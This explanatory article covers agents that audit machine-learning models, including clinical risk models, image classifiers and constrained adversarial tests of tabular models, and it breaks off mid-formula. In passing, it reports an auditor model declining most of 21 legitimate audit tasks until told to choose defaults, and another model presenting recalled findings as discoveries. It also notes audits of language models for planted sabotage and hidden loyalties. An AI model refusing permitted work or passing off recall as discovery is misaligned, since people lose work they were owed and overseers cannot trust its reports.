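# Giving automated auditing agents the domain knowledge of human experts

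## What does an auditing agent do, and what would an expert add?

Auditing a machine-learning model means finding out what the model computes and where it goes wrong, preferably before anyone relies on it. An auditing agent, or auditor, is a language model that uses tools to design tests, run them on another model, called the target model, and report what it finds. The target model can be almost anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a chatbot, an image classifier or a formula that estimates a stroke patient's risk of death.

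Interest in auditing agents comes partly from a shortage of human auditors. Anthropic built three such agents in 2025, and a main reason it gave was the number of researcher hours that human audits take. Liu and Yang note in *Computation, not weight access* (2026) that hospitals and regulators increasingly receive prediction models without the data behind them. A good overall score can hide a serious fault in such a model, for instance when the training records undercounted deaths in one group of patients. Specialists could catch many of these faults, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the volume of model outputs grows much faster than the time experts have to review them.

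A specialist contributes domain knowledge as well as time. Domain knowledge here means knowledge of the subject the target model deals with, as opposed to knowledge of machine learning. For example, a stroke physician who tests a risk model has a good idea of which kinds of patients exist and which answers would be absurd. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a family doctor who realises that a standard assumption does not hold for the patient in the room. An agent that takes over the testing needs a source of this knowledge.

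### The audit loop

Most auditing agents work in a loop. The agent forms a hypothesis about the target, builds inputs that should give different results depending on whether the hypothesis is true, runs the target on them, and revises the hypothesis based on the outputs. After a number of rounds, it writes a report.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a vision agent that looks for the visual attributes an image model relies on to recognise something, including attributes it should not need. SAIA starts with a concept, such as "teddy bear", and a model that scores every image for that concept. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then writes short programs that combine six actions: score an image, fetch the highest-scoring images from a fixed collection, generate an image from a text prompt,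 edit an existing image, summarise what several images have in common, and log results in a notebook. Editing helps the agent isolate a cause. For example, if the score drops when the agent changes only the colour of a suit, colour probably matters.

The agent must test each conclusion on new images. A separate instance of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that show the object without the attribute and should score low. An image generator makes the images and the target scores them. In the teddy-bear run, SAIA first concluded that the classifier gave higher scores to educational settings. But the highest-scoring test images showed a child interacting with the bear, and a classroom setting alone did not explain the scores, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis and began another round. The agent stops when the average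 scores of the two sets differ enough. Li and colleagues capped the process at ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four.

None of this shows that the final answer is correct. To test that, researchers build known defects, called planted flaws, into a target and score the audit against them. Li and colleagues made 130 object recognisers with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Each recogniser joins two existing models, one that detects the object, such as a bird, and one that checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If the bird appears without the beach, the recogniser lowers its score, and an adjustable factor sets how strong the reliance is. Some of the planted reliances are deliberately odd, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit.

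On this benchmark, SAIA's descriptions predicted the targets' scores better with successive rounds and ended up ahead of those from similar agents without the self-check. SAIA had more trouble with combinations of attributes, which Li and colleagues tested by planting two at once in ten extra models. When a model required both attributes, SAIA identified the pair in four cases out of five. When either was enough, it identified the pair in only one out of five, probably because it stopped looking once it had found something. For a detector that required benches to be wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that the model favored traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings.

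Planted flaws let researchers count an audit's misses and false alarms. A miss is a real problem that the audit does not report. A false alarm is a reported problem that the target does not have, or that is not a problem. To count false alarms properly, researchers also need healthy targets with no planted flaws. Planted flaws may not resemble the ones that real models pick up by accident, a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges for its own test models.

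Other agents audit language models. Anthropic has an investigator agent and developed Petri, an open-source tool it has since handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) looks for sabotage. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, to compare the tools that auditing agents use.

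SAIA judges a target entirely by its scores. It has black-box access, which means it sees only the target's outputs. An auditor with white-box access also sees the weights or the internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. On a language model, a typical black-box tool lets the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply, while a white-box tool might add a vector to the activations and show how the reply changes. The audit loop is much the same with either kind of access. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a white-box agent that reads the last results, states three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It repeated this loop an average of about four and a half times for each model component it studied. More access does not necessarily improve an audit. Liu and Yang gave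 GPT-6 Astra small simulated risk networks, and it did as well with predictions alone as it did with white-box access.

### Plausible inputs and required relations

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with nothing planted in them. CLIP, which matches images with text, scored teachers higher when they were in front of a classroom. YOLOv8, which they tested as a detector for autonomous driving, scored pedestrians higher when there was a crosswalk. On real photographs, the gap for teachers was slight (0.25 against 0.23), but pedestrians averaged 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one.

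Li and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether either of these is a defect, since the agent's job is to surface a dependency, not to judge it. The scores aren't enough to decide this, but anyone who works on road safety can. They know that people often cross away from crosswalks, so the target will be given such images. They also know that a person crossing there is still a pedestrian, so the score should not collapse when the crosswalk markings are missing.

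The expert supplies two kinds of knowledge about the target *f*, which are worth separating because they can be wrong in different ways. The first is a set *P* of plausible inputs, which could occur where the target is used. The second is a set *R* of required relations, which are statements about the target's outputs that must hold across plausible inputs. A finding is one or more inputs in *P* for which a relation in *R* fails. A strange-looking output therefore counts as a finding only if someone has grounds for believing that the input could occur and that the output violates a relation in *R*.

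A medical case makes this more exact, but it needs one piece of mathematics. Many risk models add up their inputs on the scale of log-odds. If an event has probability *p*, its log-odds are

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale runs to infinity in both directions, so a model can add and subtract effects without ever producing a probability above 1 or below 0. The same step means different things in different places. Adding 1 moves a patient from 50% to 73%, but from 2% only to about 5%.

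Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, audited models that predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 variables recorded when patients entered a large trial. One variable is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that worsens the outlook. As a required relation, with *f* giving log-odds of death:

*f*(patient with atrial fibrillation) − *f*(same patient without it) ≥ 0.

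The relation compares two inputs that are identical except for the heart rhythm. If both are plausible and the difference in output is negative, that pair is a finding. Liu and Yang planted this sort of flaw in some of their targets. They took a factor with an established direction of effect and added −2(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>ref</sub>)) to the output, where *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the same patient with the factor set to its reference value. This reverses the effect, so a factor that added 0.5 to the log-odds now subtracts 0.5.

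An expert who says "atrial fibrillation makes things worse" may not have decided whether this is true for every patient or only on average. A flexible model might follow the rule on average but break it for a few unusual people. Liu and Yang's check used the average.

The same study shows why *P* takes some thought. Most of the 25 inputs are yes-or-no, and a program that sets them freely will produce patients who cannot exist. One input records whether the patient had a CT scan and another whether that scan showed a visible infarct (an area of dead tissue), so the coding itself rules out an infarct without a scan. Other cases need a clinician, who would question a record of an unconscious patient whose speech and field of vision had been fully assessed. SAIA has no explicit *P*, and in effect its image generator determines which pictures count as plausible.

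With these definitions, expert knowledge can go wrong in four ways:

- *P* is too wide. The agent tests the target on inputs that never occur and reports what happens there. An odd risk estimate for the patient with an infarct on a scan nobody took is a false alarm.
- *P* is too narrow, and the agent never tries some real cases. If the expert thinks of stroke as a disease of the old and sets a minimum age of 60, the audit will miss whatever the model does to a 35-year-old.
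- A relation in *R* is wrong. "Risk rises with blood pressure" sounds safe, but in the trial behind these models the association is U-shaped, with worse outcomes at both ends. An agent that applied the rising rule would raise false alarms against a correct model. It would also pass a model that had the same mistake built in.
- *R* is incomplete. With no relation for atrial fibrillation, a model that has the effect backwards gets through.

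Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because they give a clinician no case to examine. A clinician can examine a false alarm and dismiss it, though doing so uses up some patience.

### Three forms the knowledge can take

An agent can be given the fact about atrial fibrillation in three forms, and Liu and Yang's stroke study contains the material for all three.

An expert can add a written constraint, which is a plausibility condition or required relation stated exactly enough for a program to check. For comparison with the language model, Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary script and gave it a list of ten factors whose direction of effect is established, including atrial fibrillation. The script computes each factor's average effect in the target and reports any negative averages. The audit requires no interpretation because the people who wrote the list did that beforehand, but the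 script will not report a reversed effect for a factor they left out.

It can also be a retrieved document, which the agent looks up while it works. Liu and Yang support their list with clinical papers, including a 1996 article titled *Acute stroke with atrial fibrillation*. An agent with that article on file would have to find it, identify the direction of the effect, decide whether the article's patients resemble the target's, and then build the pair of inputs. A document can include details that the inequality omits, such as exceptions and the strength of the evidence, but the agent could make a mistake at any of these steps.

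Sometimes the same content exists as both text and code. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) uses a radiotherapy protocol of four rules, both as text in a language model's prompt and as code run against the target's decisions. One rule escalates a request if the dose that must cover the tumour region exceeds the highest dose allowed anywhere in it. A rule like that can be coded without loss, but a guideline to be cautious with frail patients would first need at least a definition of "frail".

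Finally, the knowledge can be a learned prior, an expectation the auditor acquired in training and holds in its weights, not in any written form. In their stroke study, Liu and Yang gave the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, neither the list nor the papers. They asked it for effects "whose direction contradicts medical knowledge" without supplying that knowledge, so whatever it used about atrial fibrillation had to come from its weights.

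A learned prior is attractive because nobody has to supply it, but it is hard to inspect. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the components of one published language-model circuit, and the function of each, without running any experiments. During the analysis it never stated that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have mistaken recall for discovery. Priors can also narrow the search. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for planted reliances that ran against common associations, such as the suit detector that prefers women, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's own expectations limited which hypotheses it tried.

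## Why can't the agent work out the rules from the model and its data?

Current agents are good at working out how a target's outputs depend on its inputs when they can query it thousands of times. An agent can also compare the result with the training records, if it has them. It still needs domain knowledge to decide what is wrong, because a faulty model can give exactly the same outputs as a correct model of a slightly different world.

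### Describing a model without knowing the subject

The simulated risk networks that Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra largely tested how well it could describe them. Liu and Yang generated cohorts of 20,000 adults with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Each patient had ten clinical inputs, such as age and hypertension, and ten laboratory values, *l*<sub>1</sub> to *l*<sub>10</sub>. The laboratory values were random numbers between 0 and 10 with no medical meaning, so the auditor could not use medical knowledge to work out what they did.

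Liu and Yang then made some of these values matter. In some cohorts, a threshold raised the log-odds of death within a month by

0.9 × max(*l*<sub>3</sub> − 6, 0),

so *l*<sub>3</sub> had no effect up to 6, and each unit above 6 added 0.9. In others, the log-odds rose by up to 1.6, but only when *l*<sub>5</sub> and *l*<sub>8</sub> were both high. Control cohorts had neither relationship. Liu and Yang trained neural networks on the cohorts and asked the auditor to explain each network and write a simpler formula that reproduced its predictions. A planted relationship counted as recovered if the formula had it in the right direction and at least half as strong as in the network.

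The auditor had a calculator tool that runs short Python programs. It could see the network's weights in some runs (white-box access) but not in others (black-box access). It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, on networks of 353 to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on control networks, though with so few runs the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The strengths it recovered were 0.85 to 1.11 times the actual strengths in the network across all runs, and 0.97 to 1.10 times in the black-box runs, so seeing the weights gave no advantage.

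Calculation mattered much more. When the auditor had the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it found the interaction in only one of three runs on networks of 3,457 weights. It wrote that it could not run its planned sweep of inputs, and instead used the network's slope around one typical patient, which is a poor guide to the network's behavior far from that patient.

So an agent can describe a small network accurately while knowing nothing about the subject. But on the control networks, the agent also listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run that nobody had planted. These were small but real features of the networks, correctly measured at about 0.3 to 0.5 log-odds across a laboratory value's whole range, and the study's scoring rule did not count them as false alarms. The simulated patients, however, had no such relationships. With a real laboratory value, someone would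 have to know whether a difference of 0.4 was plausible. Nusrat and Nusrat, who hid rules in radiotherapy networks, also found it harder to judge a network without a flaw than one with a flaw.

### Too low compared with what?

Liu and Yang gave the auditor a task that did require judgement. They trained a 209-weight network on records that undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65, which can happen when patients go home to die and nobody records the death. The network's log-odds for this group were 1.6 lower than those of a network trained on unbiased records. The auditor had to list subgroups whose predicted risk was lower or higher than their other characteristics implied. In related repair tasks, it had to correct the distortion by editing the weights.

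Without the calculator, and with only a one-line instruction to answer the request, the auditor declined 17 of these 21 audit and repair tasks. It argued that a distortion "implied by other characteristics" cannot be identified from the network alone, without a reference. It also argued that how common each characteristic is (the marginal distributions) does not determine how often the characteristics occur together (the joint distribution).

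A target with two yes-or-no inputs shows that both arguments are correct. Suppose it gives log-odds of death of −1 (a probability of about 27%) to older people who do not farm, and −3 (about 5%) to everyone else. Among the young, farming makes no difference, and among non-farmers, age adds 2. If the two effects add up, older farmers should be at −1, so the target's value for them is 2 too low. But someone could equally start with the farmers, for whom age makes no difference. Farming makes no difference among the young either, so older non-farmers should be at −3, and the target's value for them is 2 too high.

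The same four numbers could therefore result from a flaw that hides deaths among older farmers or from one that exaggerates deaths among older non-farmers. The agent already has a full description of the target's behavior, so no further query can show which flaw the target has.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this problem affects additive models generally, which sum the effects of individual inputs and of combinations of inputs. The same function can be written as an "and" rule or an "or" rule, which give identical outputs but contradictory explanations. The paper proposes a convention that assigns as much of the effect as possible to individual inputs and only the remainder to their combination. This gives a unique answer, but only for a particular population of patients.

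Suppose half the patients are farmers and half are over 65. Many populations have these marginal distributions. The table shows how far each group departs from the best-fitting additive formula in three of them.

| Group | Target's log-odds | Farming unrelated to age | Nine in ten farmers are older | One in ten farmers is older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young non-farmers | −3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
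| Young farmers | −3 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Older non-farmers | −1 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Older farmers | −3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The best fit minimises the average squared error, so it stays close to the common groups and departs more from the rare ones. If a group makes up a share *w* of the patients, the fit departs from it by 2 × (1/*w*) divided by the sum of 1/*w* over all four groups. When one farmer in ten is older, older farmers are 5% of patients and their departure is 2 × 20/44.4, or 0.9. The same target therefore puts older farmers 0.9 too low in one population and only 0.1 too low in another, although the marginal distributions are identical. Lengerich and colleagues saw similar shifts when they imitated COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The strength of the effects depended on the population they assumed.

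Knowing the true population would correct the numbers in the table, but it would not show whether any of them is a fault. Comparing the model with an additive reference flags every interaction as suspect, even though some interactions are real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of pneumonia deaths in which risk fell with age among cancer patients, from a peak in the youngest adults, but rose with age among other patients. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers, but it would still show up as a departure from an additive formula.

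### Choosing a reference, or being given one

Liu and Yang next added a paragraph of explicit instruction and left the task prompts unchanged. They told the auditor to choose the most defensible option for anything left unspecified, such as a reference or a population, state its choice, and continue. The auditor did not decline in any of the next 24 audit and repair runs. Without the calculator, it now found the biased group in two runs out of three, although it put the age boundary at 70. With the calculator, it found the group in all six runs, with almost exactly the right boundaries. It raised one false alarm in six runs on the unbiased network.

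In the calculator runs, the auditor chose as its reference an additive formula fitted to an invented population, with ages from 18 to 90 and both answers to each yes-or-no question equally common. This suited the case because the unbiased network was close to additive, so a shift of 1.6 stood out. But if older women farmers really had survived more often, training would have produced the same low scores and the auditor would have reported the same group. Liu and Yang could count the finding as correct because they had altered the records themselves. A hospital would need to ask someone who knows how deaths are recorded in farming districts.

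Without the calculator, the auditor raised false alarms on the unbiased network even when the prompt stated an additive reference. This happened in all five runs that answered, two under the one-line instruction and three under the explicit one. Each time, the auditor pointed to patients with a very low value of the laboratory input, at the edge of the range, where the network does depart from additivity. The reports were true of the network but had nothing to do with undercounted deaths. The stated reference probably led the auditor to look for any departure from additivity, and the prompt didn't specify which departures matter.

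Letting the auditor choose has its own risks. In one repair task, Liu and Yang gave it the biased group and asked it to raise that group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged. The network's output is continuous in age, so it cannot jump at 65. Two women farmers just under and just over that age get almost the same change, which must be wrong by about 0.8 or more for one of them. The auditor chose to minimize the largest error, and the best solution by that standard is to add 0.8 to every patient's log-odds. It returned this answer in all three runs. A clinician who wanted to correct the risk of one small group would probably not accept a change to everyone's.

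### A real pattern that was dangerous to use

In the mid-1990s, a project centred on the University of Pittsburgh set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's records, which covered 14,199 patients admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. One of the project's programs learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

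The rule was true of the data because, as Caruana and colleagues explain, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

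The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma effect, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2015 with an additive model, which shows the effect of every input as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these two effects had the same cause as the asthma effect and thought them worth investigating.

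Caruana and colleagues could see everything the model did, but they still needed medical knowledge to tell that the asthma graph was suspicious and the cancer graph, which raised the risk, was not. An agent with only the model and its data could have described the asthma effect perfectly but not explained it, because none of the 46 inputs recorded whether a patient had gone to intensive care.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) object to calling this an error in the model. They argue that it was trained to predict survival under usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know about survival at home. The original researchers, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), were open about this gap. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, they state their assumption that patients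 at very low risk in hospital would do no worse as outpatients.

The objection is a good one, and it makes the auditor's position harder. If *f* gives the log-odds of death under usual hospital care, a negative value of

*f*(patient with asthma) − *f*(same patient without it)

is correct. If a doctor uses *f* to decide who can go home, the difference should be positive. The required relation therefore depends on how people will use the model, which neither the weights nor the training records contain. Nor do they give the size of the correction. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives patients with asthma an average risk, and calls this conservative because one might argue for a higher one.

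### Would more data or a better score reveal the fault?

A common check on a model is its accuracy on held-out patients, whose records were not used in training. In the pneumonia case, giving asthma patients a misleadingly low risk would have improved a model's accuracy on this check, because the 4,352 held-out patients came from the same hospitals, which had sent their asthma patients to intensive care too. With the asthma effect still in place, Caruana and colleagues' model had the highest AUC of the five they compared, 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.) Raising the asthma risk to a level suitable for decisions about home treatment would probably have lowered the model's AUC.

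Testing at other hospitals would not help if they treat asthma in the same way. More generally, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that good performance on past data does not guarantee that decisions based on a model will help patients. Its example is a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with a long predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a short predicted survival, but they also respond best to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, so the model separates them from the other patients better than before. The proof assumes that every patient previously received the same treatment, which was not true in the asthma case. There, deaths of asthma patients at home would probably have exposed the mistake, but only after the hospital had sent them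 away.

More records of the same kind would only make the asthma effect look more certain. Data on other diseases can also seem to confirm it. Among intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. For COVID-19, *The Risk of COVID-19 Related Hospitalsation, Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mortality* pools earlier studies and finds that the odds of death with asthma were 0.83 times the odds without it, after adjustment for other illnesses. COVID-19 patients with asthma were, if anything, less likely to enter intensive care, so the Pittsburgh explanation may not apply to them. An agent that checked the asthma rule against these figures would find support for it, although they don't show the risk for pneumonia patients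 treated at home.

Agreement between retrained models is also weak evidence. Liu and Yang trained three networks on resamples of one simulated cohort, and all three had a negative interaction between *l*<sub>3</sub> and *l*<sub>10</sub> that was absent from the formula that generated the simulated deaths.

A different kind of data could have exposed the asthma problem. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model on a study that included outpatients, and Cooper and colleagues preferred randomised trials. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to get cleaner data. Recording intensive care and adding it as an input might not be enough either, according to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), because a treatment can change the outcome the model predicts. An agent would also have to suspect that the hospitals had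 treated patients with asthma differently before it could ask for any of these data.

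## Which inputs are plausible, and how can the agent be held to them?

Rules about which inputs can occur are often easier to write than rules about outputs, because many of them follow directly from how the data are coded. The input list that Liu and Yang gave the auditor in their stroke study provides several examples. "Drowsy" and "unconscious" are separate yes-or-no inputs, so a program can set both to 1, although a patient can't be both. Four more inputs name the clinical syndrome, and at most one of them can be 1. An infarct can be recorded as visible on a scan only if the patient had a scan.

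Suppose an agent sets these eight inputs by tossing a coin for each. Three of the four combinations of drowsy and unconscious are possible, as are five of the sixteen combinations of syndromes (none, or exactly one) and three of the four combinations of scan and infarct. The share of profiles that respect all three rules is

3/4 × 5/16 × 3/4 = 45/256, or about 18%.

Another rule lowers this share further. The list has eight neurological deficits and a count, from 0 to 8, of the deficits the doctor could not assess. An unassessable deficit counts as absent, so the number of deficits present plus the count cannot exceed 8. If the agent marks each deficit present or absent with equal probability and picks the count at random, 5/9 of the profiles pass this rule, and the overall share falls to 25/256, or about 10%.

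Tests on impossible profiles do show what the target computes. In a purely additive model they can be useful, because atrial fibrillation has the same effect in every profile. But a neural network or tree model had no training records for such profiles, so its output there depends on arbitrary details of how it was fitted, and two models that agree on every possible patient could disagree widely on impossible ones.

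Including impossible profiles in an average can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that, in a model, atrial fibrillation adds 0.3 to the log-odds of death in the 10% of profiles that are possible and subtracts 0.1 in the other 90%. The average effect is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1, or −0.06. An agent that relied on this average would report that the model has the effect reversed, even though the model is right about every patient who could exist.

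Liu and Yang's auditor had the coding rules in its prompt but no patient records, so it made up test patients. Of its 1,089 checkable problem reports, 164 (15%) described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the target, either on average or in at least 5% of the training patients. They suggest that these reports may be true only for the patients the auditor made up, or may be false.

### Writing the rules down

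Much of the research on input rules comes from adversarial testing, which looks for small input changes that flip a model's decision. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes rules about the structure of the data, which inputs can change, and relationships between inputs. An auditing agent may also need to know which inputs cause others.

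| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The stroke trial took patients up to 48 hours after onset | 0 ≤ delay ≤ 48 |
| Fixed attribute | A loan applicant cannot edit a credit bureau's records | *x*′<sub>j</sub> = *x*<sub>j</sub> |
| Logical link | An infarct on a scan requires a scan | infarct ≤ scan |
| Arithmetic link | The monthly payment follows from the loan | *I* = *L r*(1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup> / ((1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup> − 1) |
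| Causal order | Age affects heart rhythm, but rhythm does not affect age | age → atrial fibrillation |

In the arithmetic rule, *L* is the amount of the loan, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of about 332. If an agent lowers the loan to 9,000 but leaves the payment at 332, it has created a loan that could not exist on those terms, because the payment should be about 299.

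Auditors should be careful about copying the list of fixed attributes used in security research. A fraud test keeps age fixed because a fraudster cannot change their age, but a medical auditor compares different patients, so it should vary age.

Causal order matters when a change to one input would normally change others. When an agent changes a patient's age from 60 to 80, it can leave the heart rhythm alone or also make atrial fibrillation more likely. Both tests use plausible patients, but the first isolates the effect of age in the model, while the second shows how the model treats typical older patients. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes recursive Shapley, a method for the second kind of test. Given a causal graph, which someone has to supply, the method starts from the inputs that have no causes in the graph and follows each change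 through to the rest.

For the other kinds of rule, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, designed a small formal language. It combines inputs and constants with ordinary arithmetic, compares the results, and joins the comparisons with "and" and "or". Their loan data needed 94 range rules, 19 fixed attributes and 10 links between inputs. Their software then turns every rule into a penalty, which is 0 when an input satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

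- *a* ≤ *b* becomes max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *a* = *b* becomes |*a* − *b*|
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties
- "A or B" becomes the smaller of the two.

A stroke patient profile that lists an infarct but no scan gets a penalty of 1. If it also lists three syndromes when only one is possible, the penalty rises by 2. Removing one syndrome lowers the total from 3 to 2, so a search can use the penalty to measure its progress toward a possible patient.

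### Rejecting, repairing and searching inside the set

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to generate inputs freely and reject those that break one. In the stroke example, the agent would need about ten draws to get one possible patient, and it can discard the impossible ones before it queries the target. But random numbers almost never satisfy an exact formula like the one for loan payments. Rejection also works badly when the agent is searching for a fault, because nothing keeps the search near possible inputs.

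The agent can instead repair an input by moving it to a nearby point in the plausible set:

Π<sub>P</sub>(*x*) = the member of *P* closest to *x*.

For a patient with several syndromes, this could mean keeping one and setting the others to 0. For a loan, a program can recalculate the payment. But a repair can undo the change that exposed the fault. Simonetto and colleagues saw this with a neural network that detects traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). A search that ignored the rules flipped the network's decision on every test record, but none of the altered records was valid. After a solver repaired them, all were valid but none flipped the decision. A genetic algorithm that treated the rules as one of its goals from the start found a valid altered version of every test record that flipped the decision.

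Another way to search inside the set is to repair the input after every step:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = Π<sub>P</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub> + *m* ⊙ Δ<sub>t</sub>).

Here Δ<sub>t</sub> is the change the search proposes, and *m* is a mask that multiplies changes to fixed attributes by 0 and all others by 1. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared masking with rejection on the same neural networks, with the same limit on the size of changes. The table gives the average, over three runs, of the number of valid records that flipped a decision.

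| Enforcement | Loan defaults | Online payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after the search | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair at every step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Repair at every step and keep fixed attributes | 2,832 | 4.3 |

The search was bad at producing valid loans, so someone who used only rejection would have wrongly concluded that the loan model was almost impossible to fool. Freezing inputs had opposite effects in the two cases. The repair step for loans corrected only the payment formula, so freezing other inputs probably stopped the search from breaking the remaining rules. The payment model relied heavily on inputs that a fraudster cannot change.

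Results on implausible inputs are also a poor guide to results on plausible ones. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested over 200 models on five tasks, including predicting survival in intensive care. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to unrestricted searches was unrelated to resistance to searches restricted to plausible inputs.

Staying inside the set at every step can, however, keep the search from reaching other valid inputs. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, tried enforcing rules at every step and found that the valid inputs sometimes formed "archipelagos", with the search confined to a small region around its starting point. They instead repaired the inputs at the end. The stroke data contain a small example of this problem. To turn a drowsy patient into an unconscious one, the agent must change two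 inputs. If it can change only one at a time and may never create an impossible patient, it has to make the patient alert first. Letting the agent make linked changes together, and starting from many different patients, should reduce the problem.

A softer approach is to keep implausible inputs but give them less weight. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a tool that gives a test input full weight up to a set distance from the real record. The weight falls to 0.1 at twice that distance and keeps shrinking beyond it. This makes sense for unlikely inputs but less so for impossible ones, because AURORA adds its penalty for broken rules only beyond the set distance. An impossible patient who differs from a real one in a single value could therefore keep full weight.

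### Learning the rules from records

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, but a program can learn some of them from data. Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that a real record breaks. Given enough patient records, "no infarct without a scan" would remain, while "no stroke patient is under 40" would be deleted once the algorithm reached a stroke patient aged 39. If the records included no stroke patients under 40, the false rule would also remain.

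Two measures of a rule set's quality are completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of real inputs that the rules accept. If it is low, *P* is too narrow, which leads to misses. Soundness is the extent to which the rules reject impossible inputs, and low soundness leads to false alarms because it makes *P* too wide.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured both on records of bank customers. To estimate soundness, they altered real records to break one of four rules written by people. A learned set of 100 rules accepted 99.1% of real customers but caught only 7.1% of the broken records. The best balance came with 5,000 rules, which accepted 88.3% and caught 75.1%. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every broken record but accepted only 14.4% of real customers. Even the 5,000-rule set would therefore have excluded more than one in ten real customers from an audit.

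Handwritten rules can also exclude real people. One of the four required students to be single and no older than 35. It held for 99.8% of the customers, which leaves roughly 90 exceptions in a dataset of 45,000. An agent that treated the rule as absolute would never test the model on a married student.

Learned rules also go out of date. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest watching how often new records break the rules, since a rise may mean that the world has changed. Learning the rules requires records, which a hospital that has bought only the model may not have.

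The two studies disagree about how much the learned rules protect a model. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that such rules make models harder to fool. They found that up to 82% of the inputs from a standard search broke the rules, and that repairing those inputs restored as much as 34% of one model's accuracy. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of rules with a search better suited to tables, and fooled a phishing detector with valid inputs in 87.6% of cases, compared with the 60% that Sheatsley and colleagues had reported. At least part of the protection in the earlier study therefore came from a weak search. An audit that finds no fault among plausible inputs may also have used a weak search.

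Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to build real web pages from the altered records of 11 phishing sites. About 55% could be made to evade the detector. Adding the learned rules gave no improvement over a search that only changed as few inputs as possible, because the rules didn't capture subtle links, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink. An auditor with access to records can keep inputs plausible with little effort by starting from a real record and changing little.

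### Explanations built on impossible inputs

An agent's tools can also produce impossible inputs. Many explanation tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The tool reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in output it causes, averaged over every possible order. But the target needs a full set of inputs every time, so the tool must fill in the ones it hasn't yet revealed.

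A common method copies them from randomly chosen records. For a record *x* and a set *S* of revealed inputs, the value is

*v*<sub>off</sub>(*S*) = average of *f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>, *x*′<sub>rest</sub>) over all records *x*′.

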